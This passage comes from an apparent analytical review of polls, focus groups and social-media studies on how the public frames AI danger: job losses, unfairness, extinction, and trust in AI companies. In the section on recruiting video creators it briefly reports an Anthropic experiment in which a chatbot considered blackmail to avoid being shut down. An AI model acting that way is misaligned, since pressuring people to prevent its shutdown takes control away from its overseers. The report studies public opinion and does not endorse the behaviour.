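Participants mentioned jobs almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI. Assuming each mention came from a different person, about 15 percent of participants brought up uncontrollable AI, which is not a tiny share given that nobody had yet shown them a warning about it. The word "Terrified" may have encouraged dramatic answers, but jobs still came first by a wide margin. The study therefore agrees with Seismic's focus groups about jobs.

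We can't tell from the themes how many people held each frame. One participant feared that companies would prefer AI because of "not needing to provide benefits like health insurance or time off", which is a complaint about employers. Others expected job losses to set off a chain reaction of poverty and social unrest, which is closer to a fear of societal collapse. Moreira and colleagues counted both under employment. Their theme of irresponsible use is just as mixed, covering crime, surveillance, exploitation by corporations and governments, energy use and violations of intellectual property.

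Moreira and colleagues also reviewed Time magazine's 2023 interviews with 100 influential people in AI. As with laypeople, the most common theme was job loss, with 13 mentions. Time's list included artists and political advisers as well as executives and scientists, so this doesn't show what AI researchers fear most. But it is a reason not to assume that people who worry about jobs misunderstand the technology.

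Jobs were also the most common worry in the survey by Li and colleagues, but a much smaller share of people mentioned them. When participants explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, 12.8 percent mentioned job losses, 11.6 percent mentioned the environment and 10.4 percent mentioned a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Another 42.9 percent wrote only positive things. Moreira and colleagues had asked people what they feared, while Li and colleagues had asked for an opinion, which could be favourable. This difference in wording probably explains much of the gap in how many people mentioned jobs, and it makes it more impressive that jobs were the top worry in both studies.

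The sample also explains some of the gap. Of Li and colleagues' participants, 93 percent used generative AI, and 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew survey that they cite. The recruitment notice didn't mention harms, to avoid attracting people with complaints, but its title, "Generative AI Perceptions and Attitudes", probably attracted enthusiasts. This matters particularly for the fairness hypothesis because the few participants who didn't use AI were more likely to object to how companies collect and use data. One of them called the technology a product of "the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". A sample with more non-users would probably have contained more complaints of this kind.

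The environmental answers show the advantage of open questions. Li and colleagues note that earlier research hadn't found the environment to be a major public concern about AI, and Clearer Thinking's list of 16 concerns, from about the same time, left out energy and water. In Li and colleagues' survey, nearly as many people mentioned the environment as mentioned jobs.

Extinction was not among the main answers, but this is weak evidence of how people see advanced AI, because the survey asked about generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT". Someone thinking about a program that drafts emails has little reason to mention superintelligence, even if the idea frightens them.

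### Dangers people recognise but don't mention

People often recognise dangers that they don't bring up themselves. After the general questions, Li and colleagues gave each participant one of 24 everyday situations involving an invented chatbot called Waso. In one, the user asked Waso for recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, the user was writing questions for a trivia night. Some participants read only how someone was using Waso and had to imagine what could go wrong, while others also read what did go wrong.

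Participants now raised physical, financial and legal harms that had hardly come up in their general answers. They mentioned bodily injury in response to the recipe and the spread of false beliefs in response to the trivia night. They named similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure, so they weren't just repeating what the researchers had told them. Li and colleagues conclude that people are aware of a wider range of risks than earlier studies suggested.

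This result supports the possibility that people believe AI could cause a catastrophe but don't think of it unprompted. It isn't proof, because none of the 24 situations involved an AI system taking over or killing large numbers of people. Participants also tended to rate physical harms as less likely than other kinds. A concrete story about a machine takeover might make people take the idea seriously, or they might just find the details implausible.

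Moreira and colleagues came closer to a direct test, though they didn't design their study as one. After writing down their fears, participants browsed a gallery of the 100 influential people and had to read the views of at least five. They then imagined themselves ten years ahead and answered the question "What do you wish we spent the money on?" by choosing between pairs of statements, from a set of 40 taken from the influential people's hopes and fears.

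"Prevent AI from destroying humanity" ranked sixth of the 40, ahead of making people more productive (seventh) and preventing AI from centralising power in a few hands (ninth). Nothing about job losses made the top ten, although the same people had written about jobs three times as often as about uncontrollable AI.

By the second task, participants had read other people's fears and had a list in front of them, and the question was now about spending. It is also hard to vote against saving humanity, however unlikely the danger. But one pair, included as an attention check, offered the chance to stop AI from turning everyone into pineapples overnight, and participants had to reject it to stay in the study. So they had at least some reason to think about whether a threat was real.

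They weren't simply ranking threats by the number of possible deaths, either. Preventing the use of AI to develop new pathogens came 34th, although an engineered pandemic is one of the more concrete ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. "Destroying humanity" is easier to understand than "novel pathogens", which sounds like a specialist's problem. The vote shows that people will give extinction high priority when a list includes it in plain words, but not that they have thought about how it might happen.

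The most common objection that Rethink Priorities recorded to the 2023 extinction statement was that other problems mattered more. That statement invited a comparison with nuclear war. In the vote, people compared extinction mostly with other hopes and fears about AI, and it did much better. The two results are compatible, because people can sincerely rank extinction from AI below nuclear war and above most other things AI might do.

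### What 48 people in Britain said

The most detailed recent focus groups come from Britain and seem to strongly support the fairness hypothesis. Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI* draws on five two-hour online groups, with 48 participants in all, held between 13 and 17 April 2026. Diffusion is a research group that also advises on political messages. According to its report, the belief that AI will benefit the rich came up "unprompted, in every room". Diane, a former teacher in Lancashire (all names are pseudonyms), said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

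Calling these remarks "unprompted" is too strong. One of the most striking quotations, "Not us. Just the billionaires", came from a participant called Mira, answering a question about who would benefit. The moderator also asked every group about the state of the country and played or presented a message about copyright that names American technology firms led by billionaires. A remark about billionaires is less spontaneous if it follows that message. The groups show that people can readily explain AI as a story about the powerful and everyone else, and that they did so in different political vocabularies, but not that this is the first thing on people's minds.

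According to Diffusion, participants rejected the idea of AI escaping human control when it came up. Kirstie, a parent in the East Midlands, called it "scaremongering" and compared it to the fears about computers before the year 2000. Freya said that you could "pull the plug out and it's gone". Dionne thought it silly that people would become "prisoners to AI". These three didn't believe the danger was real, whereas the most common objection in Rethink Priorities' research was that other problems mattered more. A campaigner would have to explain to them why a capable system might be hard to switch off before urging them to treat the danger as a priority.

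All three spoke in the same group, however. After one person has called an idea scaremongering, it is harder for others to admit that they are scared, so the next two speakers' agreement is not independent evidence. For this reason, 48 people in five groups are closer to five independent observations than to 48. Diffusion also quotes a university researcher, Millie, who thinks that AI safety focuses too much on hypothetical catastrophes. But Millie works in that field, so her view is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

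Diffusion used a survey to divide the British public into six types by their attitudes to AI, then recruited four of its five groups from four of these types. The fifth group consisted of women in marginal constituencies who were thinking of leaving the Labour Party. The most optimistic type had no group of its own, and neither did the largest, the "Disengaged Traditionalists", who make up 24.1 percent of the public. The discussions therefore probably included few people who are content with AI or who hardly think about it.

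Diffusion's own analysis shows that some participants in the groups feared runaway machines. The moderator, who was also the report's lead author, traced how participants moved from concrete things to feelings and values. One common path, more typical of people who had given up on institutions, started with AI, ChatGPT and robots, went through "machines outrunning us" and ended in dread and a sense of lost agency. Another, more typical of people who thought institutions could still act, started with the rich and powerful and ended in demands for action.

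Diffusion advises campaigners to name culprits and avoid adding to people's dread. The evidence for this is thin. Of the 48 participants, only 9 were coded as resigned, while 13 were coded as believing in action and 26 as mixed. One person did the coding and cross-checked it with an AI model. Even if the pattern is real, dread may not have caused the resignation. People who already think politics is hopeless may be more inclined to describe AI as an unstoppable force. Still, the pattern suggests that some people who don't campaign about loss of control are frightened by it and think they can do nothing about it.

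### Terminator and the junior helper

For Diffusion's survey, YouGov asked 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025 to explain AI to a friend, including "what it might mean for us all". Each person answered alone, so the survey is a useful check on the focus groups. The researchers could code answers from 2,758 people. The coders looked for metaphors, and the most common compared AI to a mind or body (23.8 percent) or to a machine (21.9 percent).

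Another 10.8 percent described AI as something supernatural, out of science fiction or beyond human control, as in "You're playing with fire. Terminator." Metaphors of power and hierarchy were less common, at 7.5 percent, and not all of them were complaints about inequality. One of Diffusion's examples compares AI to "a digital assistant, or junior helper". Diffusion's figures don't support its claim that "the public reads AI as a question of power first".

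The metaphors people use for AI are an imperfect guide to their worries. Someone can mention *Terminator* as a joke, and someone who thinks AI will make the rich richer may still describe it to a friend as a clever computer. But if people mainly saw AI as unfair, unfairness would probably come up more often when they explained what AI might mean for everyone.

Science fiction metaphors were also more common among people who were already frightened. Among the people Diffusion calls "Alarmed Populists", 97 percent were concerned about AI, only 3 percent trusted the government to control it, and 18 percent used these metaphors. Moreira and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where uncontrollable AI was a typical fear of the most fearful white participants, while more moderate ones wrote about creativity and military uses. The catastrophic frame may therefore be a minority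 view that its holders feel strongly, which an average across the whole public would hide.

### Two meanings of "loss of control"

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to describe machines that nobody can stop, but other people can easily take the phrase to mean that companies or governments will use AI to control them, or that ordinary people will lose their say over their own lives. Someone who strongly agrees with a campaigner's warning about loss of control could be thinking about their employer.

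Researchers mix these meanings too. Moreira and colleagues summarise the views shared by the public and influential people as concerns about three types of control: making AI follow human values, making its decisions transparent, and keeping power over it out of a few hands. Only the first is close to the technical meaning. In the vote, people also gave high priority to a worry about AI's owners, which readers could easily miss because the headline about AI "getting out of control" sounds like a finding about rogue machines.

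Kirstie's remarks show that "losing control" can mean very different things even to one person. She dismissed the idea of AI escaping human control, though she also said that those in charge would make ordinary people "become reliant on this technology" and then cut costs once people depended on it. An AI safety researcher might hear this as the start of gradual disempowerment, since people who depend completely on a system can't easily switch it off. But Kirstie was describing other people's plan to make money. She would probably tell a pollster, truthfully, that she was worried about losing control and not worried about AI taking over.

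A moderator can ask a follow-up question such as "Who would be in control, then?" to find out whether a participant means machines or companies that nobody can stop. A pollster with a fixed questionnaire can't do this for every ambiguous answer. Forty-eight people are too few to show how common each meaning is, but their answers can show that both exist, and a pollster can then write a separate question about each.

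## What people post and watch online

Social media posts show, imperfectly, what worries people about AI when no pollster or moderator is asking. People who post a lot are unusual, and platforms choose much of what everyone else sees. Researchers also have to pick search terms or filters before they can count anything, and those choices can determine which complaint ranks first.

### Videos on TikTok and YouTube

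Artists' grievances are the top complaint in *Memes > Doom*, a study by the newsletter Free Systems of about 25,000 videos from 2026 with more than two billion views in total. The researchers searched TikTok and YouTube for keywords associated with liking or disliking AI, then transcribed the videos. Language models discarded irrelevant videos, classified the rest as embracing or resisting AI, rechecked those classifications strictly, and assigned topics from a fixed list. The researchers checked samples by hand to set the confidence threshold for the models' classifications. They weighted topics by views, so a video with a million views counts as much as a thousand videos with a thousand views each.

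Videos that embraced AI outnumbered hostile ones by about three to one. The hostile ones covered these topics:

| Topic | Share of hostile content, weighted by views | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creative theft | 22% | A plea not to steal other people's work |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% | A test for spotting deepfake scammers |
| Job losses | 13% | A gaming creator who says AI is replacing him |
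| General dislike of AI | 13% | A list of reasons to hate AI |
| Existential risk | 8% | An interview with Geoffrey Hinton |
| Energy and data centres | 6% | A complaint about a data centre on farmland |

The six topics add up to 81 percent, and Free Systems doesn't break down the rest. Extinction ranked above energy, even though politicians critical of AI had mostly focused on data centres. Data centres mainly anger the people who live near them, who may complain to the local council instead of on TikTok.

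Complaints about creative theft are partly distributional, because companies train models on artists' work without paying for it, then sell tools that compete with the artists. But the creator who told viewers to "Pick up a pencil" was also saying that people should make art themselves, and would presumably dislike an image generator even if its makers had paid every artist. If all the videos about creative theft, jobs and energy counted as complaints about unfairness, the distributional frame would account for 41 percent of the hostile content and the catastrophic frame for 8 percent. Deepfakes and general dislike, which together make up 32 percent, don't clearly fit either frame.

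The study may also overstate how much the wider public cares about art. People who make videos for a living are creative workers. Artists on TikTok who oppose AI also use shared hashtags such as #noAI and #stopAIart, which probably makes their videos easy to find with a keyword search.

Videos about job losses often blame someone, such as Mark Zuckerberg or "Silicon Valley tech bros", and many describe how AI took one particular person's work. They therefore name a cause, as Entman's definition of a frame requires. Participants in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups rarely connected job losses to anyone or anything responsible. Both findings can be right, because someone with a culprit to blame has more reason to film a video than someone who is quietly retraining.

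Many of the most popular videos about extinction show Hinton or summarise what other well-known figures in AI have said, though one TikTok warns that AI "can be very demonic". Creators seem to be passing on experts' fear of extinction, whereas they can draw on their own experience when they complain about art and jobs.

One reader of the study objected that "Views aren't endorsement". Platforms show people AI videos whether or not they want them, and some people watch only to sneer. AI also makes videos cheap to produce, so creators will make many of them whatever the audience thinks. Another reader doubted that AI-generated memes express any opinion about AI. Memes and visual effects made up 43 percent of the favourable content, so without them the ratio of favourable to hostile videos would fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Excluding showcases of creative tools (another 15 percent) as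 well would lower it to about 1.3 to 1. These adjusted ratios are rough, because Free Systems weighted the topics by views but seems to have based the original ratio on the number of videos.

The same objection applies to the figure for extinction. Someone who watched Hinton for an hour may have come away unconvinced, and someone terrified of AI may prefer to watch something else. A single popular video could also change the figure substantially. If hostile videos drew a quarter of the two billion views, extinction videos drew about 40 million, and one video with 10 million views would make up a quarter of that.

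### Reddit, and what filters leave out

A smaller analysis of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, shows how much the results depend on search terms. An analyst used 40 search terms to collect 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026, and kept 6,374 after removing off-topic forums. Software converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and then looked for dense groups. The analyst reviewed the groups by hand and arrived at 23 topics, including job losses, regulation, distrust of AI companies, fake content and whether an AI could be a person. The largest topic contained only about 10 percent of the posts.

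Forty different searches would find a wide spread of topics almost regardless of what Reddit users care about most, so the results don't show that users spread their attention this evenly. The search terms included "AI replace jobs", "EU AI Act" and "red teaming LLM" (attacking a language model to test it), so posts about jobs, European law and technical testing were bound to turn up.

The tone within each topic depends less on the search terms. Posts about job losses, AI spam, cheating in schools and displaced artists were among the most negative, unlike posts about abstract existential risk. But software that scores tone responds to emotional language, so a calm post estimating a one in ten chance of human extinction could easily score as neutral.

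In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of search terms to find complaints about AI. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, took 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 from the 1,000 forums where such complaints were most common. The model flagged about 575,000 posts as describing harm from AI, although a manual check suggested that around three in ten of these didn't. It then sorted the flagged posts into categories, and a post could fall into several.

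Almost half the posts included ordinary frustration with AI products. Among the other categories, 40,959 posts expressed anxiety or existential distress, 34,023 concerned software that manages gig workers such as delivery drivers, 24,336 concerned job losses and 14,929 concerned deepfakes. Only 5,847 were about AI copying artists' styles. Job losses came up about four times as often as copied styles, whereas in the videos creative theft came up much more often than jobs.

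A poll question about job losses would miss the gig workers because they still have work. They complain that opaque software sets their pay unpredictably and manipulates them. These first-hand complaints are a clear example of the distributional frame.

But the filter removed much of the evidence for both frames. It accepted posts about hypothetical dangers only if the writer clearly expressed distress, so a calm argument that superintelligence could kill everyone didn't count. It also rejected posts that named no AI tool or only complained about corporate policies, which would have excluded many rants about tech billionaires. Posts about concentrated power and environmental damage were too rare to form their own categories. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the personal nature of Reddit, where over 70 percent of the posts described harm to the writer, but the filter probably contributed.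 The anxiety category combines fear of extinction with fear for one's career, so it can't show which is more common.

*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) provides a partial comparison. It classified about 152,000 social media posts on the technology's social effects. Of the posts about misinformation and deepfakes, 83 percent were negative, compared with 62 percent of those about long-term and existential risk. Many people who discuss existential risk online apparently aren't expressing alarm, and some may be curious about the risk or dispute it.

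### Left and right

Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, tried to compare political camps. The essays and about 740 Twitter accounts they studied came from people already prominent in debates about AI, so we can learn little about the public from them. For a wider view, they compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. They used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to extract claims from 10,000 posts on each platform.

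The method can't support precise figures. Brooks and Dupuis reported that 64 percent of the Bluesky claims were very negative about AI, but a reader pointed out that their chart seemed to show 15 percent. Dupuis replied that the work was "fairly low-effort and exploratory". Brooks and Dupuis also looked for agreement only on topics that both platforms discussed, which makes the two sides look more alike than they are.

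Two observations are still useful as leads. Users of both Truth Social and Bluesky distrusted tech billionaires and feared AI surveillance, which suggests that framing AI's danger as unfairness can appeal to people across party lines. Some Truth Social users also took warnings about superintelligence seriously, while Bluesky users mostly ridiculed them as hype. YouGov's polls show the opposite pattern, with liberals more worried than conservatives that AI will end humanity. Opinion may have shifted since November 2025, or Bluesky's most active users may differ from other liberals.

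### The Coxon post

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In seven posts, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of acting irresponsibly and racing towards self-improving superintelligence. The thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Similar warnings had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's resignation with two others. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which sounds like a complaint about management, while Coxon wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives.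 But Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was just as dramatic, so wording alone can't explain the difference in reach.

Coxon also had unusual support from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Amodei, the chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

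Critics in 2023 had called talk of extinction a form of marketing. Coxon was harder to dismiss in this way because he quit two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Some people still dismissed his warning, including Stewartson (2026), who in *AI could kill all humans!* regards such talk as propaganda that benefits chatbot companies.

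Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing. By September, a backlash against data centres had turned much of the public against the industry, so Coxon's audience was ready to believe the worst of it. If this is right, anger about bills and land use helped a warning about extinction spread, so the two frames don't only compete for attention.

Timing can't explain everything, though. As Stewartson recalled, an investor's ominous post about AI progress, "Something Big Is Happening", passed 100 million views in February 2026, the same month that Sharma's resignation drew about 1 million. People were evidently willing to read alarming posts about AI by then, so Sharma may just have been unlucky.

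The view counts also overstate how many people paid attention, because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one person can account for several views. The September polls showed no clear jump in general concern about AI.

### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the availability cascade, which comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. The more often they hear a fear voiced, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, and some of them repeat it to others. Belief can keep growing this way even if nobody has learned anything new about the danger.

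A related process, the information cascade, can occur even when everyone reasons well. Suppose people decide in turn whether a warning is true. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three, and each can see what earlier people decided but not their clues. If the warning was equally likely to be true or false at the outset, and the first two people both decide that it is true, there is an 80 percent chance that they are right. Even if the third person's clue points the other way, the first two outweigh it, so the sensible choice is to agree with them. The same goes for everyone after that. If a million people endorsed the warning this way, their agreement would be no better evidence than the first two clues, and there would still be a 20 percent chance that they were all wrong.

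The number of people who repeat a warning is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true, because a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Besides warnings of extinction, a cascade could spread the view that AI danger is all hype, or the claim, made in a TikTok that Free Systems found, that bottled water will disappear within a couple of years because AI is using up fresh water.

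Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is better evidence than any number of reposts, because Hubinger is in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan. But colleagues at one company share much of their information and many of their assumptions, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

Three months before Coxon's post, 27 percent of voters had already told The Argument that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Repetition may have had more effect on how readily people think of extinction without a prompt, but none of the September polls measured that.

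### Recruiting video creators

Safety groups had been trying to reach a mass audience well before September, mostly by recruiting people who already had one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work.

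The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. That topic could include automation as well as catastrophe, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about AI and work. So videos backed by safety groups don't always present AI's danger as catastrophe.

Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that one of his videos flopped at first. It was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. This wasn't a controlled test, and YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway. But it suggests that people will click on a story about a murderous AI, regardless of what they tell pollsters about their priorities.

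Such stories also tend to lose their caveats as they spread. Huxiu's Chinese article *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who Is Making Us Anxious About AI", 2026) criticizes headlines and short videos for repeating a 96 percent blackmail rate from Anthropic's research. They left out that the researchers had deliberately closed off the model's acceptable options.

A sponsored video isn't good evidence of what its maker believes. Hank Green, the YouTuber behind the SciShow episode, said in a statement quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he took the opposing views seriously. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder refused a lobbying firm's offer of payment to warn that AI would destroy humanity. Huxiu reports that the firm had already written the script and specified how frightened she should look, and wouldn't reveal who was paying.

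Some safety campaigners have focused on harm to families. According to Huxiu, the Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on a campaign for AI regulation in key American states, with advertisements in which mothers talked about their children's suicides. The institute had organised the 2023 letter about losing control of civilisation, so the advertisements suggest that it expects a family's loss to persuade more voters than a warning about humanity's future.

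The AI industry's allies pay creators too. Huxiu reports that Build American AI, which opposes regulation, offered $5,000 for each optimistic video. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation published by a campaign group in November 2026, found that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to share mostly pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't disclose a sponsor. Free Systems didn't separate paid videos from unpaid ones, so campaigners on either side may have paid for some of the fearful videos and some of the enthusiastic ones it counted.

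## How people judge those who build AI

Many people who complain about AI online also blame the people who build it. Their two main charges are that the builders enrich themselves at everyone else's expense and that they are reckless or arrogant. The first charge belongs to the distributional frame. The second fits the catastrophic frame better, because a company's recklessness matters most when its product could do enormous damage. Pollsters have collected plenty of evidence on the first charge and much less on the second.

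### Trust in AI companies

In a survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI. No other institution on the list was trusted by fewer people. Twenty percent trusted the federal government, and 43 percent trusted independent experts. The result is more believable because companies don't usually publish such unflattering findings about their own industry. However, Anthropic wants the government to require independent safety tests, and public distrust of AI companies supports the case for them.

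Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a "crisis of trust" in AI. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI*, he attributed it to people's belief that governments use the technology "to screw them over". Anthropic's survey suggests that people trust AI companies even less than they trust governments.

Other pollsters found more trust when they asked whether companies would handle AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Anthropic's question is harder to say yes to, because someone can think that a company behaves responsibly and still not want it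 to make decisions for everyone else.

Trust in businesses' use of AI has fallen fastest among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust fell from 30 to 20 percent between 2025 and 2026, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. Among adults of all ages, trust fell by only four points and was still higher than in 2023 and 2024.

Young people don't seem to give executives credit for warning about AI, either. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey for the broadcaster CNBC, in which more than three in four young Americans didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70 percent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amodei has warned about AI more prominently than Zuckerberg, yet slightly more respondents distrusted him. He is also less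 famous, and some respondents may have been unwilling to trust someone they had barely heard of.

### Who people expect to gain

The Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning economic advocacy group, and Ipsos asked American workers who would benefit from the widespread use of AI at work. Fifty-one percent said only or mostly business owners and executives, 6 percent said only or mostly workers, and about one in seven said nobody. Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people from its randomly recruited panel in June 2026, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), so the result is fairly reliable despite the sponsor's politics.

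But these workers expected employers in general to gain. A warehouse worker who thinks her manager will use AI to cut staff has a complaint about her manager but may have no opinion of OpenAI. The result is good evidence that workers expect an unfair outcome, but weaker evidence that they blame AI's builders for it.

CBS News asked more directly why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies do so to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also named scientific and medical progress and making tasks simpler. Many people must therefore believe the companies have both selfish and worthwhile motives.

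In a poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. Hardly any technology has benefited everyone, so a person could give this answer and still expect most people to be better off. Adults under 30 were more anxious than older adults about losing jobs to AI, but they were also more hopeful about such gains, which 45 percent of them called at least somewhat likely.

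Many Americans want a share of the wealth that AI produces. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies public views of business, found support for this across demographic groups in *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*. These people presumably object less to AI itself than to how its owners would divide the proceeds, though people can also want compensation for something they wish had never happened.

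### The grievance argument

Trippenbach and colleagues think that distrust of AI is part of a wider resentment. They combined their five-country survey with a trust survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, to argue that richer people welcome AI because the present system works for them, while poorer people distrust it because the system doesn't. On this view, most people see AI as one of several forces that make life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a problem in itself.

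Survey respondents often complained about social media companies and described technological change as something that happens to them. Forty-two percent thought that AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. The link between the two surveys is weak because neither shows that the people who resent institutions are the ones who worry about AI.

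An April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,562 American adults allows a better test because it asked the same people both whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives and whether the people leading its development represented their interests.

| Household income | More good than harm | More harm than good | AI's leaders don't represent my interests | Don't know enough to say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
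| Under $50,000 | 26% | 59% | 37% | 57% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 36% | 46% | 36% | 54% |
| $100,000–$200,000 | 49% | 37% | 46% | 45% |
| Over $200,000 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 48% |

The first two columns fit the grievance argument very well. The richest group expected more good than harm by two to one, and the poorest group expected more harm than good by more than two to one. But poorer people were no more likely to say that AI's builders didn't represent them, as they should have been if they disliked AI because they saw its builders as part of a system that ignores them. They were more likely to say that they didn't know enough to judge. Among those who gave an opinion, more than nine in ten of the poorest group and about 85 percent of the richest said that AI's leaders didn't represent them, a small difference compared with the one over good and harm.

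Rich people seem to expect to do well out of AI without thinking that its builders are on their side. One reason for their optimism may be that they use AI more. In the same poll, 35 percent of the richest group used AI tools very often, compared with 10 percent of the poorest, and frequent users were far more positive. If people who used AI equally often had felt the same about it regardless of income, we estimate that 50 percent of the richest group and 34 percent of the poorest would have expected more good than harm, a gap of 16 points. The real gap was 34 points. So differences in use could explain about half of the income gap, or less if some people use AI because they already like it.

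Poorer people's greater exposure to unemployment doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. Among people with jobs, 25 percent of the poorest group and 15 percent of the richest were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Anthropic even found that worry about job losses rises with education. Americans with postgraduate degrees were nearly ten points more worried than those with no more than a high school education, probably because AI can already do more of their work.

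Income affects people's hopes about AI much more than their fears. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the two separately in March 2026, 52 percent of people with household incomes over $200,000 were excited about AI, compared with 29 percent of those with incomes under $50,000. But 76 percent of the richest group and 79 percent of the poorest were concerned. This helps explain the large gap in the April 2025 poll, which asked people to weigh good against harm. Rich and poor people will answer that kind of question differently even if they fear the same amount of harm.

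Trust in science is also tied more closely to hope about AI than to fear of it. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much authority they gave to science and scientists. Thirty-seven percent of those who gave science the most authority expected AI to be very beneficial for society, compared with 18 percent of those who gave it the least. The groups differed less on risk, with 48 percent of the first and 53 percent of the second thinking AI was very risky for society. Part of the difference in hope arises because the measure of authority includes confidence that science and technology do good. Even so, if fear of AI came mainly from distrust of institutions, the two groups should have differed more on its risks.

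The evidence better supports a political version of the grievance argument. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose 20 points to 74 percent, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 percent. The parties hardly differed in their confidence in companies in 2024, but by 2026, 65 percent of Democrats lacked confidence in them, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. So people seem to judge AI partly by what they think of those in charge, but their party matters as well as their income.

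Comparing rich with poor may also fail to show whether resentment makes people fear AI, if most people at every income level feel it. Gizmodo reported a poll in which 64 percent of respondents thought things in America are "rigged for the elite". To test for an effect, a pollster would have to compare people who believe this with people on similar incomes who don't.

### A sales pitch or a confession

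Critics in 2023 took executives' warnings of extinction as a sales pitch, and some people still do. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, explained the warnings this way in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026): "It's part fundraising, it's part justifying their existence". But a distrustful listener could also take such a warning as a confession. Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, so a confession may be more believable than their ordinary claims.

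How people interpret a warning from AI companies depends on the kind of dishonesty they expect. Suppose two people distrust the companies. Both start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as its builders say, and an 80 percent chance that the builders would issue warnings if it were. The first person expects companies to hide bad news, and thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that they would warn of a danger that wasn't real. After hearing a warning, she should raise her estimate of the danger from 20 to 50 percent. The second person expects companies to exaggerate and puts the chance of a false warning at 70 percent, so he should raise his estimate only to about 22 percent.

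Most Americans don't seem to take AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as a sales pitch. Landymore reports that only 26 percent in Politico's September poll thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are accurate, at least 48 percent of Americans distrust these leaders but don't dismiss their warnings as marketing.

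Landymore goes too far in concluding that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". People who didn't call the warnings marketing may have been unsure, or may have thought the leaders were sincere but wrong. Politico's poll also took place days after Coxon gave up his stock options and Amodei called for a slowdown that could cost Anthropic money, when people probably had more reason than at any other time to see the warnings as confessions.

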